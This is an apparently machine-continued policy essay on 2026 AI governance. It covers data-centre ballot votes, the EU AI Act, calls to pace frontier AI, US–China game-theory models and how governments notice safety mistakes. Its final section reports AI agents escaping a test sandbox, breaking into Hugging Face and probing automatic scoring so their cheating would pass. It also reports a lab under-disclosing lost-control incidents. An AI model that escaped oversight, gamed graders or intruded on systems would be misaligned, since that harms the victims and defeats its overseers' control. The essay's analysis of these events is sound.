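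Data centres were different because people could vote on them directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, reported that the side that wanted to limit them won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The measures were spread over ten states. Voters worried about electricity bills, land use and local control, according to Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities opposed building one in their own community.

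Texas may go further. Ruddock (2026) notes in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that James Talarico, Texas's newly elected Democratic senator, wants to end a state data-centre tax exemption worth a projected $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, who won the race for governor, had called for a halt to construction until the legislature could pass restrictions.

These local votes are probably the most direct way American voters can affect the pace of frontier AI development, since developers need large data centres to train better models. The effect might still be small, because a company that can't build in one county can try another county, another state, or a site abroad, such as Abu Dhabi. Local opposition would have to spread to most of the places with enough land and electricity before it slowed the leading labs much, and opponents mainly complain about power bills,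 not about losing control of AI.

The new Congress meets in January 2027. Its members can hold hearings and demand documents from AI companies, and the Democratic senator Ed Markey has promised many subpoenas. Passing a strict AI law will be much harder, because Trump can veto it and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

### One European obligation, from proposal to application

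The European Union's AI Act is the best-known attempt to write one binding law for most uses of AI. Its rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, began to apply more than four years after the Commission first proposed the Act, because legislators added them halfway through the process.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act, with no specific duties for general-purpose models |
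| June 2023 | Parliament votes to add duties for "foundation models" |
| December 2023 | Parliament and the national governments agree on the final rules |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | Experts finish the code of practice that explains the duties |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin to apply to new models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to fine developers |
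| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply |

The Commission had sorted AI systems by use, so a program for screening job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not. This worked badly for a model that could do either job. After ChatGPT's release, Parliament therefore proposed duties for the developers of the models themselves.

France, Germany and Italy nearly kept binding rules for general-purpose models out of the EU's AI Act in November 2023. Mistral, a French AI startup, had lobbied hard against them, and the three governments wanted companies to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The negotiators compromised by creating two levels of duty. All developers of general-purpose models have to document them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers whose models pose a "systemic risk" also have to assess and reduce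 that risk, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The law presumes such a risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

The Act didn't specify what a good risk assessment looks like. The Commission left this to a code of practice, which independent experts wrote with comments from nearly a thousand participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups. Developers can sign the code and use it to show that they comply with the Act, but those that refuse must prove compliance another way. The final text was due by 2 May 2025 and arrived ten weeks late, which left developers just over three weeks before the duties applied.

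Companies gained some changes. Earlier drafts required developers to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the third draft listed it only as a risk they could consider. Two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the largest developers had been able to meet the experts in separate workshops, while most other participants were limited to large online meetings. The thousand participants clearly did not have equal access, though this doesn't prove that the workshops caused the change.

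Researchers who worry about advanced AI also influenced the code. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups that wrote the safety chapter, and the final code requires signatories to assess four risks in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Loss of control, which Chinese officials left out of their standards for registering chatbots, thus became part of how companies in Europe show that they obey a binding law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

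In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI and high-risk systems. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. In November, however, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the national governments agreed that these rules would apply from 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as machinery.

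The companies therefore got about half of what they asked for, and lobbying wasn't the only reason. The European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that tell companies how to comply, which gave the Commission a practical argument for waiting. European leaders had also become more worried about falling behind the United States and China. The delay applies to the rules on deploying AI in areas like hiring and education, and the duties on frontier developers remain in place.

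### The price of slow rules, and the case for them

China's rules for generative AI took effect four months after the public draft. In Europe, more than three years passed between Parliament's vote on rules for general-purpose models and the first day the Commission could fine anyone under them. During that time, developers released several generations of more capable models.

But a faster process would have given Europe a worse law. If Parliament and the governments had approved the Commission's proposal within a year, the Act would have had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators might have been reluctant to reopen it so soon. A slow process also protected American states' ability to regulate AI. The House backed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in May 2025, and a single ruler who agreed could have imposed it. Because the ban also needed the Senate's approval, which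 it did not get, California, New York and Illinois could go on to pass their own laws.

People who fear a catastrophe reasonably answer that delay is useful when legislators can correct mistakes later, as with a badly drafted rule on job applications. Delay is much more dangerous if one mistake could be permanent and companies keep building more capable models while legislators learn. But a bad rule would also be hard to repeal. Whether the veto of SB 1047 avoided a bad law or wasted a year depends mainly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

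Having many points of entry particularly helps organised industry, because a large company can afford lobbyists in Sacramento, Washington and Brussels at once. Blocking a law is also easier than passing one. Supporters of SB 1047 had to win over both houses of the legislature and the governor, while opponents needed only the governor's veto. The industry had the harder task when it wanted Congress to override the states.

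## How Washington and Beijing answered the 2026 calls to slow frontier AI

AI companies usually lobby Washington for lighter rules. In July 2026, more than a thousand of their employees asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible, and by September the head of Anthropic was arguing that the industry had to slow down. These calls are the most direct test so far of whether outside input can change the pace of frontier AI, because they were about how fast the best models improve, while most earlier requests in China and America were about safety clauses, audits, labels or working conditions.

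### What the employees asked for

The employees published their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support.

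They worried most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing their successors and each generation builds the next faster than people could. If a model's goals differ from what its developers intended, it might build successors with the same problem before anyone notices.

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies that build frontier models. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of that day's list, counted 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. A week later the total had passed 1,300, according to Gottheimer. The best-known signatories were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind.

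None of these outsiders decides national policy, but Amodei could slow down one of the leading labs himself. Experts gave Nolan the usual reason labs don't do this, which is that a company slowing down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a term from game theory.

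### Amodei's essays and OpenAI's position

The next push came on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His first post had 172 million views, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026).

Four days later, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further than the July statement, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly, although progress would still seem fast. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was doing more of the work of building AI. His second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could use a network of hijacked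 computers to take over the internet.

When others called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense, because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have had little to study during it. Current models can do both, and he thinks that even an extra year or two, if researchers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

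His plan has three steps, which governments and companies could take in a different order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this straight away.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". They would need government help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. (Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.)
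3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

By November, Amodei was asking for an American law based on five principles, which he set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would require companies to assess risks, let others test and audit their models, and accept embedded evaluators. Anthropic had already begun working with them. The law would also set speed limits, so that AI couldn't fully take over its own improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. He also admitted a tension in his strategy: a leading company has the most influence over its rivals' safety practices, but staying in the lead makes the whole field move faster.

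In the same essay he wrote that "everything is happening faster". If he is right, two months of argument had not slowed the frontier.

OpenAI's position was more tentative. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare for new capabilities. He also said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training its models. That pause was the clearest interruption of frontier development in this episode, and it was caused by an accident at the company a week before the employees published their statement.

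### The objections

The first objection is self-interest. If every lab slows down together, the leading companies, including Anthropic, keep their lead. Amodei wrote openly that coordinated pacing would buy time without sacrificing developers' commercial advantage or the American lead. Anthropic was also already trying to hold back its Chinese competitors. In July, Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that the company wanted tighter export controls because Chinese rivals were catching up through unauthorised distillation.

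Anthropic clearly has something to gain, which is a good reason to want others to check its claims. But self-interest is a much weaker explanation for the July statement, whose signatories work for competing companies, and it doesn't explain Coxon at all.

Another objection is that a slowdown would help China. Trump made this argument the day after Amodei's essay appeared. He told reporters that America was leading China in AI and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

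Amodei shares some of Trump's premises. He wrote that America and everyone else would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead, and he asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment away from China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrated it. Bauschard asks which abilities China would lead in and for how long, and doubts that a slightly better model would bring military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of promoting the AI Cold War he says he doesn't want.

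### Washington's answer

The US government had already shown that it could stop companies from offering a model. In June it took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Nolan identifies them as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company suspended to comply with export controls. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. These were real limits, but only on deployment, and they came before the employees' statement, so the statement can't have caused them.

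Trump's first response to the calls for a slowdown was hostile. On 14 September, the day after his remark about winning, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.

Fifteen days later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is his preferred term for all AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the two-page document, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and after release, and should keep the models from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and a committee of independent board members makes sure the company fixes any problems they find.

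The Accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centres that day and said he would create a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

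In early October Trump announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter in mid-October, Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Reuters reported that in early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave America far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

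The Accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, when the task force met the companies. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the agreement as "nonbinding". The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that they set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

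| Measure in 2026 | Who can enforce it | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of two Anthropic models, June | US government | Kept users from the models for 18 days; no known limit on training |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic, September | Nobody outside the company | No direct limit; evaluators can report unsafe practices |
| White House Accord, September | Nobody | No limit on training; an audit might delay a release |
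| Deadlines for auditors and controls, December | Nobody | No direct limit |
| Speed limits in Amodei's proposed law, November | The government, if Congress passed it | Would limit frontier pace |

Outside pressure probably did bring the Accord forward. Two weeks earlier, the president had thought the danger was a hoax, and it's hard to see why he would otherwise have spent an afternoon on it. But other causes are possible. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments, and the Accord's language on hacking closely follows them. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and most voters wanted more regulation. A voluntary agreement also suited companies that wanted to avoid a law.

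The outside auditor resembles Amodei's first step, but he wanted evaluators who work inside a company all the time, and an auditor might visit once a year. The Accord does not include his second step, limits on speed.

One of his September requests did become a binding rule. He had asked Washington to crack down on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres outside China, and the Commerce Department's rule on this took effect on 19 November. His essay may not have influenced the rule, since Leber and his colleagues had also warned about the gap. The rule might slow Chinese labs, but it doesn't require American labs to slow down.

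### Beijing's answer

In his July speech at the Shanghai conference, Xi asked for AI to remain under human control, which does not imply that he wanted slower progress. On 30 July, two days after the employees' statement, the Politburo resolved to deepen its programme for spreading AI through the economy.

After Amodei's essay, several news reports said "Beijing" or "China" had called it a Cold War plan. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, for example, put "Cold War tactic" in its headline and attributed the charge to China. According to ABC News, the actual phrase was "Cold War playbook" and came from a 13 September editorial in Global Times, a state-run newspaper. Such an editorial is a good sign of what the party will tolerate, and perhaps of what it wants readers to think, but it isn't a government position.

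The government's own reply was milder. Asked about the essay on 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. He neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown.

It is less clear whether the commerce ministry was responding to Amodei's essay. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry called the essay further proof that America wanted "technological hegemony in AI". But ABC News links the ministry's remarks that month to a warning from American security agencies that Chinese developers were extracting abilities from American models. The ministry was more likely responding to that warning than to the essay.

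Global Times also interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms policy, called the proposal hostile because Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI (roughly, robotics) at an institute in Shenzhen, said that once people believe a country's safety and even civilisation depend on AI, they start to treat the companies that make it as "strategic infrastructure". On that view, Chinese officials would have good reason to treat an Anthropic essay as part of American strategy, whatever its author intended.

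A state newspaper chose these three, so they don't represent the range of expert opinion in China. However, the commentator 郑, who takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously and wants talks with the United States about it, also opposed pausing all research. Among the Chinese experts in this debate, support for managing the risks together is much easier to find than support for developing AI more slowly.

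In May, Trump and Xi agreed to open official talks on AI. Before they met again in September, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended that they discuss the pace of frontier AI development, starting with how to define urgent safety concerns.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that, following the September summit in Washington, the two countries would create a channel for handling AI incidents, speed up work on military crisis communications, and hold a dialogue on AI in November. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) called the meeting "short on breakthroughs" and reported that Xi again said AI must develop under human control. The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News'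 *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

An incident channel is useful once something has gone wrong. If an AI system in an American data centre accidentally attacked Chinese computers, American officials could use the channel to explain this before anyone retaliated. The channel doesn't affect how fast either country trains its models, though officials who use it may learn to trust each other a little more.

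Trump and Xi had planned to meet again at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen on 18–19 November. The new American rule on remote computing took effect on the second day of the summit, the same day Trump spoke out against robust regulation. By early December neither government had announced any limit on frontier development.

### Why each government's choice depends on the other's

A simple model helps explain why neither government slowed frontier development. In the model, each can either slow down or race, and values the outcomes as follows. The numbers are invented, and the first in each pair is America's.

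| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **America races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *p* be the probability, as the American government sees it, that China will slow. Slowing then has an expected payoff of 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*. Racing has an expected payoff of 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*. Slowing is better if 4*p* > 1 + 2*p*, or *p* > 1/2. China's calculation is the same.

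Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both governments would most like to slow down together, but each will race if it expects the other to. They can therefore both end up racing, with a payoff of 1 each, even though neither is greedy or stupid.

Now suppose that the payoff of racing alone is 5. The expected payoff of racing becomes 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*, which is always 1 more than that of slowing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust no longer helps, because the Americans would do better by racing even if they were certain that China would slow.

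Much of the argument in 2026 was about which of these games the two countries are playing. If "whoever wins AI, wins", racing alone is the best possible result and might well be worth 5. It is worth much less if a country racing ahead alone could lose control of its own AI. Amodei's essay makes racing look worse by warning about uncontrolled AI, but it also makes slowing alone look worse by warning about a Chinese lead. If slowing alone is worth −2 instead of 0 in the first game, America needs to be more than 75% sure that China will slow too before it slows.

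The model leaves out governments' ability to slow down slightly, watch what the other side does and adjust, which makes cooperation easier than in a game played once. It also assumes that both governments control the pace of frontier AI, which neither fully does.

### What could change the payoffs

Expert advice could change how leaders value a race. Suppose racing alone has a payoff of 5, so that racing is better whatever the other government does, and scientists then convince both governments that any race carries a serious risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe in one country would probably hurt the other, so both governments' payoffs fall by 2 if either races. The payoff is now 3 for racing alone, −1 for racing together and −2 for slowing alone, while slowing together stays at 4. If *p* is the probability that the other government slows, the expected payoff is 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 2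 for slowing and 3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1 for racing. Slowing is better once *p* exceeds one half.

Advice can therefore improve the situation a lot by turning a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but only if it persuades both governments. Even then, each needs some reason to believe the other will slow down.

Verification can provide that reason, because it raises *p* when the other side really is slowing. It also makes cheating less attractive. A government that expects inspectors to catch it within a month can't race alone for long, so racing alone might be worth 2 instead of 3 in the original game, and slowing would then be worthwhile if *p* exceeded one third. This is the best argument for the tools the employees requested in July, since a promise to slow down is worth very little to a rival without them.

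Public pressure can make it politically risky to race ahead on AI, but mostly in the United States, since people in China can't easily organise to demand a slowdown. Even an American president may reasonably expect voters to be angrier about losing to China than about a race that has not yet hurt them.

A different problem, according to Salib (2026) in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, is that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. In the model, slowing together was worth 4 to each country. If it is worth only 2 to China, China's expected payoff is 2*p* from slowing and still 1 + 2*p* from racing, so China always races.

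Salib proposes threatening China's trade if it refuses a mutual deal to slow down. If the threat lowers China's payoff for racing alone from 3 to 1, then racing gives China 1 whatever America does, and slowing gives it an expected 2*p*, where *p* is the probability that America also slows. China should therefore slow if it thinks America is more than 50% likely to do so. This works only if Beijing believes that Washington would accept the cost of a trade fight, and if America has itself agreed to slow down, which it had not done in late 2026.

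Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, speaking to ABC News, asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if America wants China's help while restricting its access to advanced computing. Export controls may help preserve the American lead, but they also give Chinese leaders a reason to think that a slowdown is another way of keeping China behind.

### Agreements also have to survive at home

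The model treats each country as one player. The political scientist Robert Putnam, in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), describes international negotiation as a game on two levels. Leaders bargain with each other, and each then needs enough support at home for the deal. Putnam calls the set of deals that would get enough support a country's "win-set". Two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap, so agreement is more likely when the win-sets are large.

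In the United States, a treaty to slow AI would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. A president could sign a less formal agreement alone, but making companies obey it would probably require a new law, and the next president could abandon it, as Trump abandoned Biden's order on AI. In China, Xi needs far fewer people to agree, but he would still have to get dozens of labs, and the local governments that support them, to follow an order that costs them money.

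Putnam distinguishes between a government that breaks a deal by choice and one that breaks it because it can't get the deal through at home. A court, the Senate or an election could undo an American promise, so Beijing has more reason to fear that Washington will be unable to keep a deal. Washington has more reason to fear that Beijing will break one by choice, because little could stop Xi from changing his mind. Inspections would help with Washington's worry, but they wouldn't help Beijing predict who will win the next American election.

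A difficult legislature can help a negotiator. Trump could ask for better terms by saying that the Senate will reject anything weaker, a claim Xi would find harder to make convincingly. But a leader can also refuse a deal that people at home would accept. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, so Trump may be a bigger obstacle to a slowdown than the voters are.

Putnam also noticed that messages from one country can change opinion in the other, which he called "reverberation". The effect can be negative, and Amodei's essay is probably an example. He wrote mainly for Americans, and a hard line on China might make Washington more willing to accept a slowdown. The same passages made it easy for Global Times to present pacing as containment, which must have made it harder for a Chinese expert to support pacing publicly.

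### Whether a slowdown needs an agreement with China

John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that limits adopted by one company or country would be very hard to maintain until China, the United States and the main labs were "all sitting at the same table". He compared the situation to the nuclear arms race, in which rivals eventually had to start talking about limits. Some experts who spoke to Nolan also favoured something like arms control, with verification and limits on both sides.

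Amodei doesn't think America has to wait for this. His first two steps involve only companies and governments in democracies, and export controls are supposed to keep China from catching up in the meantime. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a similar sequence. In one of its two endings, the United States slows down while still ahead, pools its companies' computing power, uses the time to build a safer system, and then reaches an agreement with China. The group did not endorse everything the scenario's characters do.

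If America slows down while China keeps its pace, the time America gains before China catches up equals its lead. Suppose America leads by seven months and halves its speed. The gap then closes by half a month every month, so China catches up after 14 months. In that time, American labs make the progress that would have taken seven months at their old speed, so they gain seven months. If they slow down by only a quarter, China needs 28 months to catch up, and the labs again gain seven months.

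Recent estimates of America's lead over China range from four to nine months, but Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. America can't slow down for that long without being overtaken unless China slows too, which might happen through chip shortages or better protection against distillation. He therefore needs either effective export controls or an agreement with China, and pursuing export controls makes an agreement harder to reach. A slowdown of a few months looks possible without China, provided every leading American lab takes part.

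People who reject any slowdown object to giving up any of the lead. Trump's remarks imply that a lead is valuable in itself and that being overtaken would be a disaster. If so, even a few months are too much to lose, and an agreement doesn't help much because China might cheat. The disagreement with Amodei is mostly about which danger is greater. Someone who thinks labs could lose control of their models within a year or two should be willing to give up most of a seven-month lead to prevent it, but people who consider the danger a hoax have no reason to give up even a week.

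## Which system notices and corrects mistakes about AI safety

People who expect labs to lose control of AI soon and people who call the danger a hoax can't both be right. Governments may find out who is wrong from warnings, tests and small accidents, or from a large accident. A political system can be good at noticing mistakes but poor at correcting them, or the reverse.

### Fast orders and slow news

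A ruler with final authority can act quickly once he knows about a problem. Beijing already makes developers register and test chatbots before release, and it could probably remove a dangerous model from every Chinese app store within a day. No company could delay the order by suing. Testing rules that apply to every company also protect the careful ones, which would otherwise lose time and money on tests their rivals skip.

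Pluralistic governments can sometimes do this too. The US government did it with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, but it had to rely on export controls, which were not designed for the purpose.

But the ruler first has to hear about the problem, and much of his information comes from people whose careers depend on pleasing him. Chinese leaders judge provincial officials partly by economic growth, which gives the officials a reason to exaggerate it. In *Juking the Stats?* (2016), the political scientist Jeremy Wallace compared each province's reported growth with the growth in its electricity use, which usually rises along with output but gets less attention from superiors. The gap was wider in years when a province changed leaders. A shift from steelmaking to services could also open up a gap, but it wouldn't follow the timing of leadership changes.

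In a later book, *Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts* (2022), Wallace argues that after Mao the party ran the country by a few numbers, such as growth and investment. Officials worked hard to raise them and neglected things nobody counted, including pollution and debt. The AI+ plan now sets numerical targets for adoption, but AI policy has no comparable figures for accidents or near misses. If Wallace is right, Beijing will hear much more about hospitals adopting AI than about AI giving bad advice in them.

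The economist Amartya Sen made the best-known argument about how badly things can go when leaders don't hear bad news. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he claims that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy, because a free press reports hunger early and a government facing elections is under strong pressure to respond. In China's famine of 1958–61, which killed perhaps 30 million people, local officials competed to report large harvests. At the worst point, the leadership believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did.

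Critics have disputed the absolute claim, citing severe hunger under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Sen himself described a more important limit, which is that the press rarely gives chronic undernourishment prominent coverage. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that India's higher ordinary death rate caused more extra deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had, even though India had a free press throughout. A free press may similarly be much better at exposing an AI system that attacks a hospital than one that makes slightly worse decisions in every hospital.

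### Zero-Covid as a test

China's response to Covid-19 shows what central authority does well and badly. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues in a private chat group about a new illness resembling SARS. Police reprimanded him four days later. Officials said there was no clear evidence that the disease spread between people, and did not confirm that it did until 20 January. Three days after that, they locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million.

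In *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues (2020) modelled how the disease spread as people travelled. They estimated that China would have had 67 times as many cases by the end of February without the restrictions, and 95% fewer if the same restrictions had started three weeks earlier. Three weeks is roughly the time between Li's warning and the lockdown. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because no government would have closed a city over one doctor's message, but punishing him can't have sped up the response.

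For the next two years the policy, known as zero-Covid, worked well at preventing deaths. By late 2022 China had officially recorded just over 5,000 deaths, and the United States more than a million. The Chinese figure is probably too low, but not by nearly enough to close that gap.

Then the Omicron variant arrived, which spread too easily for lockdowns to contain without doing too much harm. Most of Shanghai's 25 million people spent about two months confined in spring 2022. In May, the Politburo Standing Committee told officials to fight anyone who doubted or denied the policy. When the head of the World Health Organization called it unsustainable a few days later, censors removed his remarks from Chinese social media. Local officials could lose their jobs over an outbreak, so they concentrated on testing and quarantine. In late November, only 40% of people over 80 had received a booster.

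The government loosened some rules on 11 November. Protests followed in many cities at the end of the month, and on 7 December the government dropped most of the remaining restrictions with little preparation. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao et al., 2023) estimated 1.87 million extra deaths among people aged 30 and over in the next two months. The range is wide, from 0.71 to 4.43 million, because official figures were so poor that the estimate had to rely on university obituaries and internet searches. The government reported about 83,000 hospital deaths.

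Even so, 1.87 million deaths is about 0.13% of China's population, and the United States had lost about 0.33% of its people to Covid by the end of 2022. Judged by deaths alone, China's centralised government may well have done better, despite silencing an early warning and botching the end of its Covid policy. But it was bad at changing course. The leadership noticed outbreaks much faster than it noticed that its policy had stopped working, because officials had to report cases, while reporting that the policy was wrong was dangerous. Criticism of an AI strategy that Xi has publicly praised would probably reach him just as slowly.

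### When everyone knows and nobody acts

Americans had plenty of information about Covid. States and universities published death counts every day, and people could criticise the president freely. More than a million people still died, partly because governors, courts and two administrations disagreed about what to do.

The same could happen with AI. In the United States, employees, scientists, journalists, rival companies and state officials can raise an alarm, and no one can silence all of them. But industry can lobby against a new law, either chamber of Congress can block it, and the next president can undo whatever the last one did without Congress. Trump, for example, revoked Biden's order on sharing safety tests eighteen months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

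In June 2026, before the break-in, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, also warned that AI was only months away from making cyber threats dramatically worse. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that senior American officials turn over every four years, so a president's support for an idea may not last long enough for agencies to carry it out.

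Dividing power can also make it harder to know whom to blame. Sania and colleagues examined fragmented surveillance systems in which so many parties shared responsibility that accountability became diffuse, which helped entrench the systems.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models, working as agents, escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They reached five customer datasets.

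Hugging Face stopped the attack, told the police and published a warning on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July it found evidence that the attackers were its own agents, and it announced this a day later. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not known about the breach for about a week. The public therefore learned of the attack because the victim was a separate company that wanted to talk about it.

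Outsiders also corrected OpenAI's explanation of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI (2026) first said that the agents had been trying to obtain the test's solutions. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, then studied about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. They concluded that the agents already had a way to produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that their cheating would pass. This matters for prevention because hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed that goal.

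OpenAI requested the outside investigation and restricted it to events between 7 and 13 July, although the activity leading to the attack had begun in May. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a full technical report when other AI executives demanded details. OpenAI published one on 26 August but left out the instructions it had given the agents.

State officials wanted more. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August, as its Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird joined a coalition of states demanding transparency. California opened an investigation in September and sued on 16 November.

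In a lawsuit, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. No court has ruled on the allegations, but if these figures are correct, an official with subpoena power can uncover incidents that voluntary disclosure leaves out.

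Bonta used California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state's new frontier AI law was less useful because, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, officials said the break-in fell below the law's threshold for mandatory reporting. For example, the law's clause on loss of control covers only cases that cause death or injury.

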